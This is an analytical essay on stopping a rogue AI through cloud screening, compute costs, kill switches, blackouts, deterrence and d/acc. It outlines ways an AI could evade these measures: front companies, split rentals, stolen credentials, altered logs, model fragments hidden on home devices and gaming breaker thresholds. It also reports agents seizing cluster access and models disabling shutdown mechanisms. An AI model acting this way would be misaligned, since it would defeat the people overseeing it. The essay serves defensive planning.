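The rule reaches customers through the supplier. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and who owns those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve that warning sign before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule still applies when a customer rents through a middleman. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that data centres may therefore need to know their customers' customers.

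These checks look for ownership in particular countries, so they could work well against a Chinese company but do almost nothing about a rogue AI. An AI renting through a front company in London would pass. It could also stay below the threshold. Still, once data centres keep records of their customers, a government could require them to check other things, such as whether a named and reachable person is responsible for the work.

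The rule's legal footing is uncertain too. BIS used to say that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a proposed Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. If a court agreed that it needed them, data centres might lose their main legal reason to screen customers. The AI Overwatch Act, in the same defence package as the Chip Security Act, also has provisions on remote access by Chinese AI companies.

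### Watching what customers run

Cloud companies can also look for suspicious work by customers they have already accepted. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) explains why this may become more important. After a developer finishes training a model, users can still improve its results by letting it reason for longer, giving it better tools, or connecting it to restricted data. The paper calls these non-model gains. Many rules assume instead that a model's abilities are settled when training ends. Longer reasoning uses more computing power, which a cloud company can measure.

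A company that sells computing power can screen customers in three ways. It can verify who they are, and it can scan their activity for signs of particular misuse, such as work on a pathogen. It can also look for unusual patterns of computing, such as a sudden surge that might come from thousands of attempts to find software flaws. These checks look most promising when combined. For example, if a scan flags possible misuse during a surge, the company could be justified in inspecting selected records, unless the work fits the known business of a verified customer.

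How much a cloud company can see depends on what it rents out. If it runs the model for the customer, it may be able to scan requests and answers automatically. If it rents out bare servers, it sees little more than network traffic and electricity use. A rogue AI with its own copy of a model would choose bare servers, and its traffic might look much like that of a company that runs AI agents all day. Goemans and colleagues doubt that a misuser's computing would stay unusual enough to stand out.

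Privacy technology makes screening harder. With confidential computing, the chip keeps a customer's data encrypted in memory, so even the cloud company can't read it. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this, and Hendrycks and colleagues would use the same features to verify that nobody has tampered with the chips. But the encryption would hide a rogue AI's work just as well. Goemans and colleagues suggest that further advances could allow some monitoring without exposing the data, but they question whether it would be legal or affordable at the necessary scale. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells cloud services, so they have reason to know the obstacles but may also have an interest in stressing them.

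### What a million dollars a month rents

Suppose again that a chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent. A month has about 730 hours, so an eight-chip server costs:

8 × $2.50 × 730 = $14,600 a month

An AI that spent $1 million a month could rent 68 servers, though prices vary with the chip, the provider and the length of the contract. At $5 an hour it could rent 34, and at $1.25 it could rent 137.

| Chips | What the number represents | Cost per month | Approximate power |
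|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | One server | $14,600 | 10 kW |
| 544 | 68 servers | $993,000 | 0.7 MW |
| 750 | Threshold in the US remote-access rule | $1.4 million | 0.9 MW |
| 100,000 | xAI's Colossus data centre when it opened in 2024 | $183 million | 125 MW |

The largest data centres are now several times the size of Colossus in 2024. Renting even as much computing power as Colossus had then would cost the AI about 180 times as much as renting 68 servers. Stealing the money might not be the hardest part, since the $1.5 billion that hackers took from Bybit would cover eight months' rent. But few companies have 100,000 chips to rent, and before accepting a new customer they negotiate for months, ask for deposits, and want assurance that the customer will still be there next year.

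The AI could instead spread its rentals over many providers. Reaching 100,000 chips would take about 184 accounts of 68 servers each. If providers closed 5% of these accounts every month, each acting alone, the AI would have to replace about nine a month, a minor inconvenience. But if providers shared what they found, one closed account could expose the others through a common payment method or piece of software.

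### Easy to stop, or too many rentals to police?

AI safety researchers have argued about how much of this a society could prevent. Segerie (2024) warned in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that an AI able to copy itself and adapt in the wild could bring the world close to a point of no return. If such an AI can earn more per hour than its chips cost, it can spend the surplus on more chips and keep growing.

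How fast a rogue AI can grow by renting servers depends heavily on its profit margin. If it starts with one server and earns 10% more than it spends, it can rent 10% more servers each month. At that rate, it takes over eight years to reach 12,500 servers, or 100,000 chips. If it earns twice what it spends, it takes about 14 months. One reader doubted that the margin would last, because companies would run similar AI agents for profit, and the competition would push the price of the work down towards the cost of the chips.

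Screening can slow a rogue AI's growth even if the AI can still rent servers. If an AI earns 10% more than it spends, and paying people to rent servers for it raises its costs by 10%, it stops growing. This wouldn't work against an AI that funds itself with stolen money.

Another critic thought that crime would be hard to stop but that payments for computers would be "relatively easy to stop". An AI would have to hide constantly, and it would attract more notice the more work it did. It would also have far less computing power than the leading developers, so it would fall behind their systems unless it could improve itself just as fast.

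Others replied that preventing small rentals would mean policing everyone who rents or buys a single eight-chip server. Huge numbers of chips are already untracked, including the graphics cards in gaming computers. An AI could pay people to buy chips in shops, set up fake start-ups, or put servers in ordinary office buildings. If it worked as dozens of separate cells, investigators who found one might learn nothing about the rest. One participant said they had just rented three eight-chip servers without an identity check. The new US rule would hardly change that, because 24 chips are far below its threshold.

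They also estimated how small such an operation could be. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of fast memory. If a leading model takes up 5 terabytes, it needs at least eight servers, which cost about $117,000 a month. A model twice that size might need twenty, at $292,000 a month. Each server would hold part of the model and pass its results to the next, so an ordinary data-centre connection might be fast enough. By one estimate, twenty servers could together produce about 15,000 words or parts of words a second. If each copy of the AI needs 50 a second, the servers could run 300 copies, or about two per chip. The earlier illustration of ten per chip was optimistic for a model this large.

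The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Those who thought small operations would be hard to shut down did not claim that a rogue AI could get even 5% of the world's AI chips, and they expected its share to shrink as producers took more care over new chips. The critic was mostly talking about an AI that spends large sums. Given the evidence about prices and sales, anyone can rent one server but hardly anyone can rent 100,000 chips unnoticed, so both sides are probably right.

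They differ more on whether a small operation matters. It may not matter much while developers are racing ahead with far more computing power. But if governments decided to slow AI development because it had become dangerous, a hidden AI that kept improving would make the slowdown less effective. One participant guessed that powerful rogue AIs could make a serious attempt to slow down 20% less likely to work.

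### Stolen capacity and smaller models

A rogue AI may be able to use chips that someone else is already paying for. If it steals the login to a company's cloud account, the company has already passed every identity check, and the chips are still where they should be. In July 2026, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters without renting anything. If a rogue AI could secretly use 1% of a data centre with 100,000 chips, it would have 1,000 chips, which is more than it could rent for $1 million a month.

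Owners are in the best position to catch unauthorised use of their chips, because they can compare the work the chips are doing with the work that someone asked for. They also have a good reason to look, since idle or stolen chips cost them money. But an AI with administrator access might be able to alter the records. Owners could get a second record by measuring each rack's electricity use with meters that the data centre's computers can't change. This would show work on chips that should be idle, but not a job disguised as one the owner had approved.

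Open-weight models also weaken the chokepoint, because many run on modest hardware. A model with 600 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 300 gigabytes and fits on one eight-chip server. Smaller models can make up for some of their weakness by running longer. Goemans and colleagues cite a four-billion-parameter model that used a new technique for combining many attempts and performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from early 2025. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller model's weights take up 8 gigabytes, which fits on many gaming cards.

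Working longer still takes chip time, so chips remain necessary. But a fixed threshold for chips becomes less effective as software improves, just as a fixed threshold for models does. If the number of chips needed for a given task halved every year, after three years 750 chips could do what had once taken 6,000.

Better software also helps the large developers, so a rogue AI with 500 chips would remain far behind a company with 100,000. This gap protects people if the AI has to outcompete the company, for instance by designing a better successor. It offers less protection when a task already takes little computing power, as with the attacks on AISI's hardened network.

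Hendrycks and colleagues expect unauthorised use to become harder and more expensive as chips with stronger protections gradually replace today's. But the old chips won't disappear, and data centres that upgrade may sell their H100s second-hand. An AI trying to buy a few dozen servers would then have more sellers to choose from. Nvidia's location tool works with the H100 generation but can't cryptographically verify those chips as it can newer ones.

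## Could a rogue AI be cut off at a cost society can bear?

Checks on chip rentals, DNA orders and bank accounts will sometimes fail. People would then have to cut the rogue AI off from the computers, networks and power it runs on, which is called containment. They need much of the same infrastructure themselves, so their options depend partly on how long they can live without it.

### Three classes of response

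Gruetzemacher's framework for this situation sets aside incidents in which regaining control is impossible, because a response would come too late. It divides the "extremely costly" ones by cause. In an adversarial incident, an AI deliberately works against human control, as a rogue AI would. An accidental incident involves no such intention, as when trading agents might react to one another faster than anyone can follow and drain a market of money, or a country might rely on AI for so long that its people forget how to manage without it.

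An AI needs data centres, networks and power, and eventually factories and robots. Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how much of this infrastructure they shut down.

| Class | Scale | Against an adversary | After an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One facility at most | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Parts of the critical infrastructure | Shutting down networks and computing | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, dividing national networks |
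| 2 | Critical infrastructure over wide areas | Cutting power and stopping factories | Shutdowns across several countries |

The attack on Hugging Face needed only a Class 0 response, because the agents ran on OpenAI's hardware. A Class 2 response could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, and Gruetzemacher reserves it for cases where humanity is about to be completely disempowered.

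He suggests moving to a stronger class of response once an incident has done about as much damage as that response would. This rule works better for accidents than for a rogue AI, which could keep the visible damage low until it is too entrenched to remove. Acting would be least disruptive just after an escape, when the AI still depends on a few identifiable computers. It may have done no damage by then, so governments would have to act on the damage they expect.

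### Circuit-breakers and escalation

US stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. They stop again at 13%, and at 20% they close for the day. These halts, called circuit-breakers, interrupted trading four times in March 2020. They work because falling prices can cause more selling, and a pause gives people time to find out what is happening. Nuclear reactors also shut down automatically when they leave safe limits, and Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, point to similar systems in refineries and chemical plants.

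Gruetzemacher wants circuit-breakers for AI accidents and thinks companies and governments could install them now with little political difficulty. The breakers should fail safe, meaning that AI systems disconnect if a breaker malfunctions or someone tampers with it. A false alarm does little harm if operators can restart quickly.

A rogue AI that knew the limit was 7% could stop at 6.9%. It could also set off false alarms until annoyed operators disabled the breaker, or wait for the restart. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes planned escalation against an adversary, which he takes from Cold War nuclear strategy. Governments would prepare a series of steps, from isolating one system to cutting power, and each step would need approval from a higher level. Each would stay in force until someone had verified that the threat was gone. This plan would make the response harder to exploit but slower.

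Developers are in the best position to act early. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes OpenAI's new procedure, in which an AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This default is sensible because staff must pause the activity if they are still unsure. But 30 minutes may be too long, since the agents in the PaperCut attacks took over a school's network in seven minutes.

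The monitor also has to detect the problem. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, and Axios reports that half went undetected in all ten trials. The monitoring caught only eight of the 40 every time. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the figures don't show how much ordinary misbehaviour the monitoring would miss.

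### Pulling the plug on one data centre

If the developer fails or refuses to act, officials could try to cut the data centre's electricity. But Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state authorities in the United States could legally do this quickly. If the company wouldn't cooperate, the realistic route would be through the courts. Officials also might not know which building to cut off, and cutting the grid connection might not be enough, since data centres that lost theirs in two recent events kept running on backup power.

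Congress is considering several bills on AI shutdowns. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down dangerous systems. In September, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track another bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government has rejected calls for a kill switch. Colgan and colleagues object that current US proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

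Gruetzemacher proposes that large power plants and grids keep a physical shutdown control that people can operate quickly and that no command over a network can override. Restarting would require two people with physical credentials. A simple version is a hand-operated switch that disconnects the generator without going through the plant's computers. An AI that had taken over those computers couldn't prevent the shutdown or reverse it.

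Shutting down a power plant to stop a rogue AI would also cut off the surrounding town's electricity. A switch at the data centre that disconnected its batteries and generators as well as the grid would stop the AI without affecting the neighbours' supply. It would also solve the backup-power problem that Colgan and colleagues describe, though officials would still need the legal right to enter the building and use the switch.

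Stopping the agents may not undo what they have started. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system, which may carry it out after the agent stops. NCSC guidance published in August recommends preparing to restrict network access and to cut the links between agents and the computers running their models.

### An AI that has already spread

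An off switch in one building would do little to stop an AI with copies in fifty countries. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three last resorts that the United States could in theory use alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, where they would produce electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. By his rough estimate, strongly affecting a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. Nobody knows how much equipment inside buildings would fail, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and retaliate.

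Shutting down the internet would avoid that danger, but it has no central off-switch and much of it belongs to organisations outside the United States. A partial shutdown could slow the AI's spread but would not remove existing copies, which people would then have to hunt for without the internet.

Vermeer finds it more promising to use specialised AI tools, none of which exist yet, to delete the rogue AI or use up the computing power it needs. The tools' owners could give them whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal its chips. But a tool under tight human control may be too limited to win, and giving it more freedom might let it escape too.

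Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, so the priorities are to prevent a crisis and to plan before one begins. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, so his doubts apply only to improvised global action. He suggests that countries with plans in place could instead coordinate many local and national responses.

If copies survive, even a successful shutdown only pauses the AI. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides pieces of its model file on many people's home devices, along with a small program that reads the news and reassembles the file when the shutdown ends. A 5-terabyte model would fit on 5,000 devices at one gigabyte each. Running the model across home internet connections would be extremely slow, so the AI would probably need to get proper servers again, giving cloud companies another chance to catch it.

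He therefore wants responders to find and remove the remaining copies before lifting the restrictions. Data centres could restart in a "safe mode" with limited functions while engineers check them. Replacing all the affected hardware would remove the copies more reliably, but he doubts anyone would do so unless the damage had been close to existential.

### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, just after half past twelve, the electricity grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds. Trains stopped between stations, card payments failed, and mobile networks went down as their batteries ran out. Hospitals switched to generators. Operators had restored almost all of the supply by the next morning. Spanish authorities linked several deaths to the blackout, and Spain's main employers' federation estimated the economic cost at €1.6 billion, about 0.1% of annual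 GDP.

A rich country can survive half a day without power at a cost that looks small next to that of a catastrophe. At the same rate, a week would cost Spain about €22 billion. The real figure would be higher because the damage accelerates as generators run out of fuel, water pumps stop, refrigerated medicines spoil and shops run out of food. Operators also restarted the Spanish grid with help from France and Morocco, which couldn't have helped if their own grids had been shut down too.

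Shutting down computing alone does less immediate harm. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted banks, messaging apps and many other services around the world for much of a day, but the power stayed on. However, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is becoming essential to running the energy grid, which also powers it. They also expect AI to replace workers, leaving fewer people who could step in. If grid operators can no longer balance supply and demand by hand, switching off the AI may cause blackouts.

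Gruetzemacher therefore calls for two kinds of resilience. One keeps recovery possible, and includes the physical controls at power plants and robots that stop working unless people regularly renew their authorisation. The other makes a shutdown survivable, with supplies of food and medicine, and backup power for hospitals and water systems. He would start with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, though he says no government has acted on their findings. These reserves would also help in a storm or a war.

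A cheaper shutdown also changes when a government should be willing to order one. If a shutdown costs C, works with chance e and would prevent damage L when the threat is real, it is worth ordering when the chance that the threat is real is greater than:

C ÷ (e × L)

Suppose a shutdown costs €22 billion (C), the loss it is meant to prevent is €220 billion (L), and it works half the time. The government should then act if it is more than 20% sure the threat is real. If preparation cuts the cost to €5.5 billion, the threshold falls to 5%. Acting at the lower threshold could save days, and Gruetzemacher's window after an escape may be short. It would also lead to more false alarms, so each shutdown has to cause few deaths as well as cost little.

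### What officials wanted to know

RAND has tested how officials might make these decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises, held in 2025, in which current and former US officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had done it and were spreading worldwide.

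The players first had to work out who was responsible. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for war, but if a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks, and they couldn't do both. They also didn't know which systems they could shut down separately, which infrastructure to disconnect first, or what harm their emergency measures would cause. Even after learning that an AI was behind the attack, they didn't know its goal.

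Some steps made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and preparing to disable dangerous robots. Governments could plan these steps now and list the systems involved. The exercises are weak evidence about how a real crisis would go, because each lasted two hours and the designers had decided that the AI would spread, but they are better evidence of what experienced officials don't know.

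Somani and colleagues found a similar gap in industry, where companies' safety frameworks have no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The RAND team wants developers to set up escalation procedures and practise them regularly, and governments to consider making developers report incidents. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). For incidents that cross borders, Chatham House suggests that international organisations prepare procedures they can use without waiting for a treaty.

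### Whether the threat of shutdown would deter an AI

Gruetzemacher and Vitalik Buterin hope that an AI unsure of success won't try to take over. This would work only if the AI weighs risks, has something to lose and believes that people would carry out a threat to cut it off.

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to an AI, being caught is worth 0, and behaving itself is worth W. Attempting a takeover has a higher expected value than behaving only if the chance of success is greater than W%. If hardening cuts that chance from 50% to 10%, an AI whose W is between 10 and 50 would now do better by behaving.

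| The AI's situation | W | Tries at 50%? | Tries at 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already powerful | 60 | No | No |
| Trusted, with some influence | 30 | Yes | No |
| Expects replacement soon | 5 | Yes | Yes |

Hardening deters only the AI in the middle row. Buterin is writing about an AI that already holds a powerful position and so has a lot to lose, but early rogue systems may be closer to the last row. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* points out that a misaligned AI would have its own alignment problem, because it couldn't be sure a successor would share its goals. If it can't safely build one, it might decide escaping is its best chance. Gruetzemacher also accepts that a system expecting to be replaced might take large risks.

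Present agents show little sign of weighing risks in this way. Those that attacked Hugging Face were after information that could not have improved their scores. Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026) describes experiments in which some models altered or disabled the mechanism meant to shut them down so that they could finish their tasks. They seem to have treated shutdown as an obstacle to remove rather than a punishment to fear. A more capable AI might plan further ahead, but it might also overestimate its chances.

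Whether the AI believes the threat is the condition people can influence most. An AI that can read *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* has good reason to doubt that American officials would cut its power in time. Gruetzemacher argues for preparing because regular shutdown drills and full food reserves would make the threat more believable. The AI must also expect to be spared if it behaves well. If people would shut down every advanced system at the first sign of trouble from one, an AI that saw trouble coming would have less reason to hold back.

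An AI that holds back from attacking may only be waiting for better odds, which could come as people hand over more infrastructure to AI. Deterrence may therefore delay an attack without preventing it. Defenders would gain from the delay if they used it to keep strengthening their defences, but they couldn't tell a deterred AI from a harmless one. It would be unwise to rely on deterrence to make up for a weaker defence.

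### Who controls the off-switch

A control that can stop every robot in a country is valuable to anyone who wants power over that country. An AI that stole the authorisation keys could keep its own robots running and stop everyone else's, or it could threaten to black out a city. Vitalik Buterin warns that a powerful AI could easily take over top-down defences and turn them against people. If robots are designed to stop when they lose the authorisation signal, an attacker who can't steal the keys might instead jam the signal and stop the robots that deliver food.

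Governments could also abuse the power to shut down AI systems by using it against a company they disliked or a model that helped their critics. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, and governments have often ordered them during protests and elections. Of the American bills, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown in a catastrophic emergency, while the AI Emergency Button Act would leave that decision mainly to developers, Világgazdaság reports. Developers compete with one another and lose money whenever their systems are off, so they have reasons to wait too long.

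Local switches reduce both dangers because nobody can use all of them at once, but they make a national shutdown slower. For larger shutdowns, the law could require approval from two independent authorities and make each order expire after a few days unless a court renewed it. This time limit would restrain a government, but a hidden AI could learn from the law how long it had to wait.

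## How far does hardening overlap with defensive technology strategies?

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, distrusts central off-switches because of a wider programme he calls d/acc. Hardening society against rogue AI would use many of the same tools. But d/acc grew out of an argument about technology in general, and its supporters also want to protect people from governments and companies, including those that might run the defences.

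### What the "d" stands for

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto calling for faster technological progress with very few reservations. A month later, in *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) agreed that delaying technology is harmful but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed. He called his position d/acc, where "acc" means acceleration and "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. "Differential" refers to an older idea from the effective altruism movement of developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones, instead of speeding up or slowing down everything.

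Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, explains why he wants to combine defence, decentralization and technological progress by considering what happens when each is missing. If people spread technology widely but neglect defence, attacks get easier, and eventually someone offers protection in return for permanent power. If they build defences but let a central authority run them, that authority may become the danger. If they try to stop technological progress, whoever cheats gets ahead.

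Vitalik Buterin thinks defence and freedom support each other. Switzerland's mountains made it hard to invade, which helped the Swiss keep power in their cantons without a strong central ruler to protect them. With d/acc, he wants to use technology to get the same effect in places without mountains.

The 2023 essay divides defence into four fields, two physical and two digital. Large-scale physical defence includes missile shields, but Buterin considers resilient infrastructure more underrated, since most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than blasts or radiation. Small-scale physical defence mostly means biodefence. He divides the digital world by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence covers cases where nearly everyone agrees, such as theft from an online wallet. Information defence covers cases where people disagree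 about whether there was an attack at all, such as the spread of a political claim that half the country believes.

His favourite example of information defence is Community Notes, the system that lets users of X add corrections to posts. It favours notes that people with different political views rate as helpful. Suppose 1,000 supporters of one party approve a note that everyone else dislikes, while 100 people from each side approve another. A simple vote would pick the first note, but Community Notes would favour the second. An AI with thousands of fake accounts couldn't win just by outnumbering real users. It would have to imitate people on both sides for long enough to look genuine, which is harder but still possible.

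### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. In its worse ending, an American company called OpenBrain wrongly believes it has aligned its AI, and a system called Consensus-1 eventually takes control of the world and kills everyone.

Vitalik Buterin's July 2025 reply to AI 2027 objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though cures for cancer and ageing exist by 2029. He leaves aside how soon such an AI might arrive and whether it would be dangerous by default. He then examines three ways the AI could defeat people: disease, hacking and persuasion. He argues that the first two could fail, based on a calculation of disease transmission and his claim that cybersecurity will come to favour defenders. He concludes that the leading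 AI's ability to eliminate humanity is "a knob", a setting that people can change. If he is right, people can make the leading AI less able to win as well as trying to make sure it is benevolent, which is their only option in AI 2027.

His argument depends on the same three conditions as his biological defences: local control of physical security, defences that the AI can't hack all at once, and news and online information that no single AI controls.

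He thinks local control is uncertain, because governments might all buy their security systems from one contractor for convenience, or they might choose locally developed and open-source ones. To meet the condition on information, he wants media that no single company dominates, and AI assistants that run on people's own devices and act in their interests. A person arguing with a superintelligent persuader would then have help from an AI analyst that was only slightly less intelligent. He accepts that such assistants are unlikely to reach everyone within a few years, but thinks it may be enough if politicians, civil servants and key programmers have them.

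Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that defensive tools will arrive on time just because they are possible. He asked where people could find an AI that talks users out of delusions that chatbots have encouraged, and why nobody had built one beforehand. His example is a fair warning about relying on the market, but it doesn't show that a government with a budget and a deadline would fail too.

Even if all three conditions hold, they may not be enough. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) accepts that they could prevent a sudden, total victory for the AI, but not that they would let people win the war that followed. France might have a power grid that no AI could hack and still face an army of robots built in the world's two largest economies. Buterin's conditions therefore protect people best against an AI that has to win quickly, before it has its own factories, such as a rogue AI that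 has just escaped. They protect people less well against Consensus-1, which does not have to win quickly.

### Shared projects and who pays for them

People who want to harden society and supporters of d/acc agree on many projects, including secure software, clean indoor air, early detection of new pathogens, and infrastructure that keeps working when supplies or networks fail.

Defensive measures are harder to fund than to agree on, because infrastructure owners bear only part of the losses from an attack. Buterin suggests making owners and operators legally liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm. This would give laboratories, cloud companies and water utilities a reason to improve their security. A court wouldn't need to know which model was responsible or how its developer had trained it.

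The threat of a lawsuit is a weak incentive for security when the damage would be much larger than the owner's wealth. Suppose a utility is worth $50 million, and each year there is a one-in-10,000 chance that an AI uses its computers to do $10 billion of damage. Preventing this is worth $1 million a year to society (0.0001 × $10 billion). But the utility can't lose more than it has, so prevention is worth only $5,000 a year to its owners (0.0001 × $50 million). Governments could narrow the gap by requiring insurance, since an insurer with more to lose would demand better security. Liability also does nothing if the AI takes over, because there may be no courts left.

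Open-source projects have a different problem, since many of them earn nothing. Buterin has spent years designing ways to fund work that benefits everyone. In his latest scheme, called deep funding, jurors compare two projects at a time and judge which contributed more to a third, instead of judging what a project is worth to humanity. AI models fill in the missing comparisons, and the jurors' answers determine which models' answers count. The method might direct money to an obscure component that attackers would look for because thousands of other programs depend on it.

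### Armour or gatekeepers

Many measures for denying resources to a rogue AI rely on gatekeepers. Banks and cloud companies check their customers, DNA suppliers refuse suspicious orders, and governments track chips. Vitalik Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", which means making targets harder to harm instead of trying to find every attacker.

This is partly because he sees the people in charge as a source of danger. He points to the World Health Organization, which was slow to acknowledge that the Covid-19 virus spread through the air. His 2025 essay also lists customer checks, surveillance and "debanking", in which banks close the accounts of people or businesses that they or officials dislike, as harms that badly designed AI liability could cause.

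Cryptography could make some checks more acceptable to him. With a zero-knowledge proof, a person can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Someone with a signed passport chip could prove to a website that they are a citizen of some country and have no other account on the site, without revealing who they are. This would also limit a rogue AI, since it would need 1,000 willing or deceived people to open 1,000 accounts, though it wouldn't stop an AI that needed only one account.

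Buterin accepts some central control. In January 2025 he said that if liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical time. One way would be to register industrial AI hardware and verify its location, much as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. A more advanced way would be to fit each machine with a chip that lets it run only if three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, sign an authorisation every week. The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could switch off a rival's computers and keep their own running.

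Because all three bodies must sign, stopping the machines is much easier than keeping them running. An AI would have to capture all three to keep the machines running during a pause, but only one to disable the defenders' computers. The scheme would also not cover older and consumer hardware. Buterin deliberately leaves consumer devices out, and he regards both liability and the pause as temporary, since a task that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years.

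The main difference from export controls is that everyone would face the same limit. Rules that keep chips from particular countries or "rogue actors" are based on the assumption that everyone else is trustworthy. Buterin considers militaries the most likely cause of a catastrophe with superintelligent AI, and governments would probably exempt their own militaries from such rules.

Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better where it is feasible, but says it often isn't. He argues that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because it isn't feasible for everyone to wear body armour all day. Buterin had made almost the same point in 2023, so the two differ mostly on how often armour is feasible. Protecting a building's air or a pump's controls plainly is feasible. Nobody has good armour against a large bomb, so access to bomb materials has to stay restricted.

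People disagree more sharply about open-weight models. Buterin thinks opposing them is risky because defence becomes unrealistic when one developer gets far ahead of the others, and open models help the others keep up. He adds that being open source doesn't justify making the most advanced AI more capable. Kokotajlo agrees with him on open models. But Zvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, points out that an open-weight model can't have a kill switch, since its developer doesn't control the copies.

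Each open release therefore gives more people a model that could go rogue and also gives more defenders a tool to resist one. Which effect matters more depends on what the defenders lack. A government that can't access the best closed models might gain a lot. The schools with outdated print servers would gain very little, because they needed someone to install a patch.

### Bostrom's case for central control

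Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that hardening will eventually fail. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) defines a vulnerable world as one in which civilisation will almost certainly be devastated at some level of technology unless it has left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, there is no effective global government, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would use a weapon of mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

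In one of his thought experiments, scientists discover that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Suppose a million people have the skill to do it, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so within the year is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

Bostrom concludes that if a single person could destroy a city and nothing could protect the victims, a general ability to keep the world safe would require far more preventive policing and global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", which continuously uploads video and sound for machines to interpret. The example shows how much surveillance might be necessary.

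If defences made 99% of these attacks fail, about one would succeed every hundred years, and the chance of at least one success in a decade would be about 10%. If gatekeepers also stopped nine out of ten attempts from starting, that chance would fall to about 1%. The hypothesis is therefore a reason to use both defence and gatekeeping, and its case for extreme surveillance applies only to weapons that are easy to make and that nobody can defend against. DNA screening is a much milder form of policing than such surveillance.

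A surveillance system would also be a poor defence against rogue AI in particular. Because it would watch people, it might catch the AI's human helpers but miss much of what the AI does on servers. If the AI took over the system, it would know where everyone was and what they were planning. A world run through one such system would fail all three of Buterin's conditions.

Buterin's polls suggest that central control would be unpopular too. In 2023 he asked people on social media whether they would rather see one group monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start or see it delayed by ten years for everyone. Most chose delay in all nine versions of the poll, by at least two to one in seven of them. However, his followers aren't a representative sample of the public, and their dislike of a monopoly doesn't show that the alternative is safe.

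### Defenders that may side with the attacker

If a superintelligent AI existed, people would probably ask AI systems to design their defences. One commenter on the republished essay pointed out that in AI 2027, all the best AIs belong to the same coalition. Those AIs could fail to invent a defence that would block their takeover, or make a poor version of it. More developers might not help, because companies train their systems on similar data by similar methods.

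This objection applies well beyond Buterin's essay. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says people will need "powerful, aligned AI for defense", including to protect against rogue agents in real time. He warns against using this need as an excuse for recklessness. But if the defending AI is misaligned, and it has been given access to every network to protect them, it would not need to break in.

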